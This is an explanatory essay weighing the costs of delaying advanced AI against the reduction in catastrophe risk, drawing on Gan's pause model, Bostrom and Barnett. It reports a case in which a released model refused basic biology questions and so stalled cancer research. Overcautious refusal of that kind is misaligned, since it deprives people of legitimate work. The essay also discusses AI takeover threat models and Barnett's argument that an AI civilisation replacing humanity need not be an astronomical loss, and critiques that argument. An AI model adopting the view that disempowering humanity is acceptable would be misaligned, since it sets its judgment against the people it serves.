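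Without safety knowledge, the strongest model at the end of the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so they need at least 17 months. Under the promises, they have 30 months, the normal 18 plus the extra 12. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no rule could keep both promises.

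### Learn first, develop later

Both promises can be kept under one rule if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. For the first 12 months, the developer stops improving its models and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then proceeds as it would have without the rule, so every capability arrives exactly a year late.

Growing computing power makes this possible. In the scenario, it doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. At full speed, half of the developer's computing power would have gone to research on stronger models. A year later, an eighth of the larger total equals that half, so the developer can keep its original pace and spend the other seven-eighths on safety. What researchers learned in the first year also protects people from every later model.

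The table compares this rule with full speed and with the cheapest version that would work if Gan's assumed productivity were correct. The loss is the value of AI services that customers would otherwise have received.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Loss over five years | Loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None | None |
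| Learn for 12 months, then all spare power to safety | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% | 100% |
| The same | As assumed | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare power with customers | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

Under that rule, customers receive nothing for 30 months, but the five-year loss is only 13 per cent because AI services would be far more valuable in the later years, when customers get them in full. If the full-speed path took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would rise to 43 per cent.

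Gan counts only services to customers. He leaves out the deaths that would result from delaying medical advances, so his figures alone are not enough to judge whether the rule is worthwhile. The earlier comparison of deaths gives a rough benchmark: the highest break-even reduction in extinction risk for a one-year delay was about 0.75 percentage points. Gan's rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 67 points. If every catastrophe meant extinction, the rule would be worthwhile even if it achieved only about a ninetieth of that reduction.

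### Judgments in place of measurements

The 67 points depend on numbers that nobody has measured. The 75 per cent risk, the 18 months and the year's lead are all judgments by the AI Futures Project, as is the figure Gan uses to set the productivity of safety research. The group thinks that requiring companies to show their models are safe would reduce the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that reduction as the result of a 12-month pause and calculates that, to achieve it, a month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. His model therefore builds in the group's optimism about safety research and provides no independent evidence for it.

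Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the surveys with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If every danger in his scenario were scaled down so that the risk at full speed was 5 per cent, the risk under the 12-month rule would be about 0.3 per cent. This reduction of 4.7 percentage points would still be about six times the largest break-even. Uncertainty about the productivity of safety research is therefore more serious than uncertainty about the size of the risk, unless the risk is below about 1 per cent.

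If safety research achieved nothing, some slowdowns would make people less safe. Minimum shares of computing power that delayed the end of the scenario by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer. Making researchers use old models would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Someone who fears AI but thinks alignment research is mostly useless could therefore consistently oppose such rules.

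Gan also assumes that computing power would keep doubling every six months regardless of the rule. It would grow 32-fold over the 30 months, even though the developer would have no income from customers throughout. Investors might not fund this growth, and with less computing power the developer could not return to its original pace as easily. The version with 7.5 months of learning is more believable because customers receive about 39 per cent of the computing power once development resumes.

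Bostrom and Gan seem to disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, an immediate 12-month pause lowers the risk most, because the current model is fairly safe and the knowledge gained protects people from all later models. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a developer that waits too long to pause has already taken much of the risk. A later pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons also lose much of their value. If research productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause begins in the tenth month and lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

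Both conditions are plausible and close to what Bostrom expects. But the three-point difference is small compared with the benefit of pausing at all. Gan's scenario also begins only once AI can do all software engineering, so even his immediate pause would come fairly late by Bostrom's standards.

### When delay creates new dangers

The world could become more dangerous during the wait. Bostrom points out that AI just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons, control swarms of armed drones or destabilise governments. A pause would keep such systems in use without the stronger AI that might defend against them. His formula adds these dangers to the death rate before superintelligence is launched. With a constant death rate of 0.75 per cent and slow safety research, an extra 0.5 per cent yearly chance of dying in such a disaster would shorten the best wait from 11.4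 years to 6.6, if superintelligence would remove the danger.

This is a reason for a shorter wait only if superintelligence would provide the defence. Governments could also reduce some of these dangers during a pause, for example by restricting access to the most dangerous existing models. The danger would then depend on how they used the pause as well as how long it lasted.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a badly designed pause can itself do harm. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules or continue in secret. If the law exempted national security, armed forces might take over the research and put more effort into destructive uses. Countries that had agreed to stop might accuse one another of cheating, and strict enforcement could require so much surveillance that it led towards totalitarian government.

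A pause that came too early might achieve nothing and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, allowing a sudden leap when it ended. In Gan's model, faster progress after an early pause lowers the risk slightly even if researchers learn nothing, because people spend less time with each dangerous AI model. This assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the risk per month. If the monthly risk more than doubled, the leap could increase the total risk.

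Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A lead of only a few months therefore allows only a short pause. Government bans and international agreements can provide more time but are harder to end. Officials might keep postponing the launch. If most of them were neither old nor ill, they would also have less to lose by waiting than many of the people they governed.

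The risk that a pause becomes a permanent ban matters more when the pause would achieve less. In Bostrom's fast-research case, waiting 3.9 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to 1,231, so the wait is worthwhile unless the chance of a permanent ban exceeds about 45 per cent. In his slow-research case, waiting 8 months adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120, so even a 0.1 per cent chance of a permanent ban would outweigh the gain. With a more realistic death rate that rises with age, the best wait is 8.4 years, which adds about 80 years to life expectancy and is worthwhile if the chance of a permanent ban is no more than 7 per cent.

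## Ethical arguments about whose interests count

Bostrom's waiting times count only people who are already alive. Two decades earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), he had asked what would be lost through delay if everyone who might ever live counts too. He imagines that humanity will one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay would then prevent roughly that many lives, or more than ten trillion per second.

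This is his cautious estimate. If computers could run human minds, he thinks each star might power 10⁴² operations a second, while a brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. The loss would then be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space sooner. On these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity, but extinction would lose the whole future and delay only a small part of it. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he reckons that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

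To see where this figure comes from, suppose the galaxies would support the same number of people for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of that time. One percentage point of extinction risk also loses 1 per cent of the expected total. For a future that lasts T years, a delay of d years breaks even at

Δp = d / T

The number of people cancels out because it is on both sides of the comparison, so the result would be the same if humanity survived for a billion years without ever leaving Earth. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

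How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how long humanity can expect to survive. If other dangers still gave humanity a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction every year after advanced AI arrived, it could expect to last about 1,000 years, and a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of destruction by 0.1 percentage points to break even. Discounting future welfare has a similar effect. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the delay worth accepting to reduce the risk by one percentage point falls from 10 million years to about one year. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually think it wrong to count later welfare for less, though he doubts that they can avoid it entirely if the future might contain infinitely many people.

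In the title of Bostrom's paper, "astronomical waste" refers to what is lost through delay. People who cite the paper today often use the phrase for what extinction would destroy, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting view gives a different answer. If nobody then alive would live to see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people of that time. He considered this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension within people's lifetimes below 1 per cent. Anyone who lived long enough to benefit might gain an immensely long life, and would want both speed and safety. His 2026 model quantifies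 the trade-off between the two.

The person-affecting view also leaves out nearly everyone born in the distant future. A large policy changes when people meet and have children, so different sperm fertilise different eggs. After enough generations, hardly anyone would have existed both with and without the policy. These people cannot be worse off because of a delay, since they would never have been born without it. Critics of the view object that the same reasoning would excuse leaving a poisoned planet to people who would not otherwise have existed.

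### If AI carried on without us

Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI development, denies that Bostrom's reasoning applies to AI. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end everything of value on Earth for good, but an AI that killed or permanently disempowered humanity might go on to build an interstellar civilisation. If its members had lives worth living, the far future would keep its value and the loss would fall only on the eight billion people now alive. Barnett considers that an absolute disaster, but not an astronomical one. He thinks people who treat it as astronomical are favouring humans simply because they are human, which an impartial utilitarian has no reason to do.

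Bostrom's definition of existential risk partly supports this reading. It refers to the destruction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. But it also covers outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail that life's potential, such as an AI filling the galaxies with factories and leaving no conscious minds.

Nobody knows whether AI successors would be conscious. Barnett points out that many people in the effective altruism movement, where he encountered this argument for delay, believe that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. On that theory, the right kind of AI would be conscious. One critic objected that equal moral value is a strong claim and that Barnett gives no evidence for it. Barnett replied that an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than a human one, and that without evidence we should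 suspend judgment.

This reply works only if the good and bad possibilities balance almost exactly. If the expected value of an AI-run future is a fraction q of the value of a human-run one, a takeover loses 1 − q of the future's value. With q at 0.9, the break-even for a one-year delay rises from a ten-millionth of a percentage point to a millionth. For it to reach 0.24 points, the earlier figure for 20 million deaths a year, q would have to be within about one two-millionth of 1. Anyone who gives future lives full weight and expects AI successors to be even slightly worse than humans therefore comes close to Bostrom's conclusion.

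Barnett could answer that such estimates are too arbitrary to use. That answer is more plausible, but it would also mean that nobody can rely on Bostrom's calculation or on a claim that AI successors would be just as good.

There are also reasons to think a takeover would make the future worse on average. An AI that killed billions of people to take control would probably not care much about anyone's welfare. Humans who kept control could create conscious AIs if they came to value such lives. They could also hand over power later, but could not take it back after a takeover. However, people might exploit conscious AIs, as they exploit many animals, so the comparison does not entirely favour human control.

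Some of Barnett's critics value human civilisation and would prefer it to continue even if an AI that replaced it had a worthwhile existence. Barnett asks whether "our values" means his own, those of people now alive or those of the species, and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the preference sounds. This is a fair challenge to an impartial utilitarian, but most people are not utilitarians. They care what happens to their grandchildren, their languages and their unfinished work after they die. An AI takeover would frustrate those wishes, so some of the loss would fall on people alive today.

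### Present people and speculative futures

Barnett also objects that if 10²³ possible people count fully, the billions now alive count for almost nothing, which he calls "a ghastly moral stance". This objection would hold even if a takeover did end all value. Governments do not base other policies on forecasts for the next billion years, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. He would accept a slowdown only given solid evidence that it would greatly reduce the risk of extinction.

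Someone could agree with most of this and still favour a delay, because extinction would also kill the people now alive. The earlier break-evens for a one-year delay, 0.24 and 0.75 percentage points, exclude the interests of future generations. Fast progress could also harm living people without killing them, for example through mass unemployment or by giving a few companies too much power.

Barnett admits that his case depends largely on the risk of extinction being low. He thinks people now alive should favour acceleration if they put that risk below about 15 per cent, and that delay makes sense if they put it above about 50 per cent. But the break-even points given earlier depend on how much of the risk a delay would remove, as well as on how large the risk is. At a risk of 15 per cent, a one-year delay would benefit people alive today if it removed more than about 4 per cent of that risk.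 The threshold falls to 1.4 per cent if a year of delay leads to 20 million deaths instead of 62 million.

### What an exchange rate implies

People can express their view of delay as an exchange rate, meaning how many percentage points existential risk would have to fall for them to accept another year of delay. Bostrom's 2003 argument implies a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Others might require 0.1 points or a whole point.

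Each rate implies a weight for future people. Let W be the weight of all future generations together, measured in deaths of people now alive. Extinction then costs N + W instead of N, where N is the present population of 8.3 billion. If a delay of d years costs D deaths a year, a person who is just willing to accept it for a risk reduction of Δp must believe that

W = d × D / Δp − N

For a one-year delay, this gives the following weights.

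| Risk reduction demanded for one year | Weight of future generations if delay costs 62 million deaths | Weight if delay costs 20 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Below zero | Below zero |
| 0.1 points | 6.5 times everyone alive | 1.4 times everyone alive |
| 0.01 points | 74 times everyone alive | 23 times everyone alive |
| A ten-millionth of a point | 7.5 million times everyone alive | 2.4 million times everyone alive |

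A rate of 0.1 points does not reflect great concern for the distant future. If the population stays at 8.3 billion and people live for 80 years, about 104 million are born each year. At 62 million deaths, giving full weight to everyone born in the next five centuries, and none to anyone after them, would use up the weight of 6.5 times everyone alive. At 20 million deaths, the weight would cover little more than one century of births. If humanity survived for a million years and every future person counted equally, each would count for about 1/1,900 of a living person in the first case and 1/8,900 in the second.

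The implied weight falls further if the patients AI would help gain only a few more years. In the earlier example, 20 million patients gained 10 years each, and the break-even counted in years of life was 0.06 points. Someone who required 0.1 points would therefore give future generations no weight.

A person can demand a full point without thinking that future people have negative value, if they believe delay does harm that these death counts leave out. In Jones's model with logarithmic utility, a year's delay to faster growth was worth 0.73 points and a year's delay to halving mortality was worth 0.50, or about 1.2 points together if they simply add up. Someone might also think that the world runs a substantial risk of nuclear war or engineered disease every year, and that advanced AI would remove it. Two people can therefore state the same rate for very different reasons, and asking them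 what harm they think delay does would reveal more than asking for the rate.

### Killing and letting die

All of these calculations treat a death from delay as equal to a death from AI. Andreessen goes further and calls deaths from slower AI "a form of murder". The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* describes a milder charge, that anyone who wants to slow AI is "essentially letting people die". Its guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, disputes the promised cure that the charge depends on.

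Most people think it is worse to drown someone than to fail to rescue them. If they are right, delaying AI could be justified even if more people died than would have without the delay, or wrong even if fewer did, depending on which deaths someone causes and which they only allow.

Barnett thinks a forced slowdown harms patients. He compares a government that stops companies from developing a cure to someone who prevents an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. A critic answered that the disease kills the patient, rather than the slowdown, and that people would blame a factory whose pollution gave someone cancer but not a scientist who retired a year before discovering the cure.

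A government ban is more like stopping a surgeon than declining to help, because it blocks a rescue. But developing advanced AI also endangers bystanders. If the surgeon's equipment had a one-in-ten chance of blowing up the hospital, the police would be right to stop the operation, and few people would call them murderers if the patient died. The police would still need good evidence of the danger, because stopping a safe operation over a rumour would be a serious wrong.

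How the slowdown happens also matters. A company that postpones its own next model is like a scientist who retires, but a hospital that has to stop using a diagnostic tool comes much closer to harming its patients. Supporting a slowdown also differs from murder because its supporters do not intend to kill anyone.

The accusation also applies to developers. Someone who launches AI with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is responsible for an expected 83 million deaths, and would have caused them directly. If causing a death is ten times as bad as allowing one, and delay only allows deaths, the break-even in the example with 20 million deaths a year falls from 0.24 percentage points to 0.024. If a ban also counts as causing deaths, the break-even stays at 0.24.

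The comparison can be reversed for a government. A government that bans AI causes the delay, while one that does nothing merely allows the catastrophe that the developer causes, so the break-even would rise to 2.4 points. But few people would excuse a government on those grounds, since protecting citizens from being killed by others is one of its main duties.

### Imposing a risk and imposing a wait

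A surgeon may not perform a dangerous operation on a patient who refuses it, even if it would probably help. Bostrom's heart patient stands for billions of people who may disagree, and hardly any of them have agreed to let a few companies risk their lives. If developing advanced AI requires similar consent, developers have no right to take that risk, even if the average person would gain from it.

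Launching advanced AI could kill people who never agreed to the risk, but dying patients have not agreed to wait for its benefits either. If every policy needed everyone's consent, neither a launch nor a forced delay would be allowed. However, a right not to be killed is usually stronger than a claim to a medicine that nobody has invented, and patients cannot demand that researchers work faster. Patients have a stronger complaint when a government stops researchers who are willing to continue.

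Since nobody can get everyone's agreement, another approach is to ask what each person would accept for the sake of their own survival. Suppose advanced AI would immediately lower everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and that the chance of extinction is small.

| Person | Chance of dying during a one-year wait | Break-even for that person |
|---|---|---|
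| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | About zero |
| 80-year-old | 5%, as an illustration | About 4.9 points |
| Gravely ill patient | 50%, as an illustration | About 50 points |

A one-year delay that lowered the risk by 2 points would be very good for the 20-year-old and bad for the other two. The break-even of 0.75 points for the whole population does not show this difference. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, most of today's 80-year-olds would die before then with or without the delay, and people now about 70 would have the most to lose from it.

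A government that imposed a delay could compensate some of the people the delay harmed, whereas nobody could compensate the victims of extinction. The government could, for example, spend more on existing medicine or let dying patients try unproven treatments. These measures would do little for a person with Alzheimer's disease if no treatment worked, but they would help many others.

### The old, the sick and the poor

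Adding up lives or years also treats a benefit as equally important whoever receives it. Many philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom (2026) considers this view as an argument for launching advanced AI earlier, because the people who gain most from speed are old or ill and have little time left.

The "full cup" argument opposes this view. Someone who is 80 has already had nearly a full cup of life, while someone who dies at 20 has had much less. If the worst off are the people who get the least out of their whole lives, they are mostly the young, and extinction would kill all of them.

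The argument that older people have a weaker claim to extra years, because they have already had more of a full life, depends on how far AI could extend life. If rejuvenation allowed people to live for 1,400 years, an 80-year-old would have had about 6 per cent of a full life and a 20-year-old about 1 per cent, so the older person would have almost as strong a claim to the rest. If AI could add only 10 years to a normal lifespan, the argument would remain as strong.

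Even a large adjustment for age changes the break-even much less than counting future generations does. The break-even is 0.24 percentage points if deaths among the 20 million mostly old patients count the same as other deaths, 0.12 if they count half as much, and 0.48 if they count twice as much. Giving future generations full weight could lower it by a factor of more than a million.

The position of the poor is harder to judge. In Jones's model, people with below-average incomes accept more risk because extra consumption is worth more to them. They would also gain from new treatments if these eventually became cheap enough. If the treatments never reached them, they would share the risk of extinction and get nothing in return. Poor countries also have young populations, so on average their people would lose more years of life if everyone died.

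Priority for the worst off is therefore a doubtful reason to hurry AI development. It much more clearly supports getting existing drugs to the millions of people who die each year without them, which carries no risk of extinction and does not depend on how fast AI develops.

### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist who uses AI in medicine, hopes for delays in AI development even though she has more to gain from a cancer cure than most people. She explained why in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026. At 20, she learned that she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother, who also carries it, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson is now 35, and surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks before she wrote the article. Amodei once mentored her and helped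 her enter the field.

Her reasoning is partly factual. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, citing limits on data, experiments and trials. She says most experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than AI company leaders do. She thinks scientists have not yet made full use of the AI they have. Her own students now describe an analysis of medical data in plain English and let AI carry it out.

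Pierson would welcome more powerful AI if its only result were a cure for cancer. But she thinks institutions are not ready for its other effects, and she cites the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 as an example. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to make biological weapons, so at first the company blocked most basic questions about biology, which made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A few days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. The interruption lasted a few weeks, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #175*. The episode suggests that releasing a model before anyone knows how to control its misuse can delay medical research.

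AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) reports that the professor would accept a longer wait for medical advances if it gave society more time to deal with job losses, inequality, surveillance, warfare and the loss of meaning in people's lives. Most of these problems would affect people who are already alive, so her case does not depend on the interests of future generations.

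Her willingness to wait is good evidence that a person can have a lot at stake in a cure and still prefer a slower pace. It is weaker evidence of how much she would sacrifice, because by her own forecast the cure would probably come too late for her anyway. Someone who agreed with Amodei's forecast would give up far more by waiting.

Pierson can accept that wait for herself, but not on behalf of a patient with advanced cancer. A democratic government can impose a wait on both, and opinion polls can help show whether most citizens would support it. The answers depend heavily on the wording. For example, a question about slowing AI "until it is safe" implies that waiting will make it safe and omits the patients, while one about holding back technology that could cure cancer omits the danger. A fair question would have to give the length of the delay, the expected number of deaths and the likely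 fall in risk, but experts do not agree on any of those figures.

Even a well-worded poll would show only what people want and believe, not how dangerous AI is or whether a year of research would make it safer. It also could not include young children or people not yet born, who might live with the result for longest. If 70 per cent of respondents favoured a delay, the other 30 per cent might include most of the people who would die because of it.
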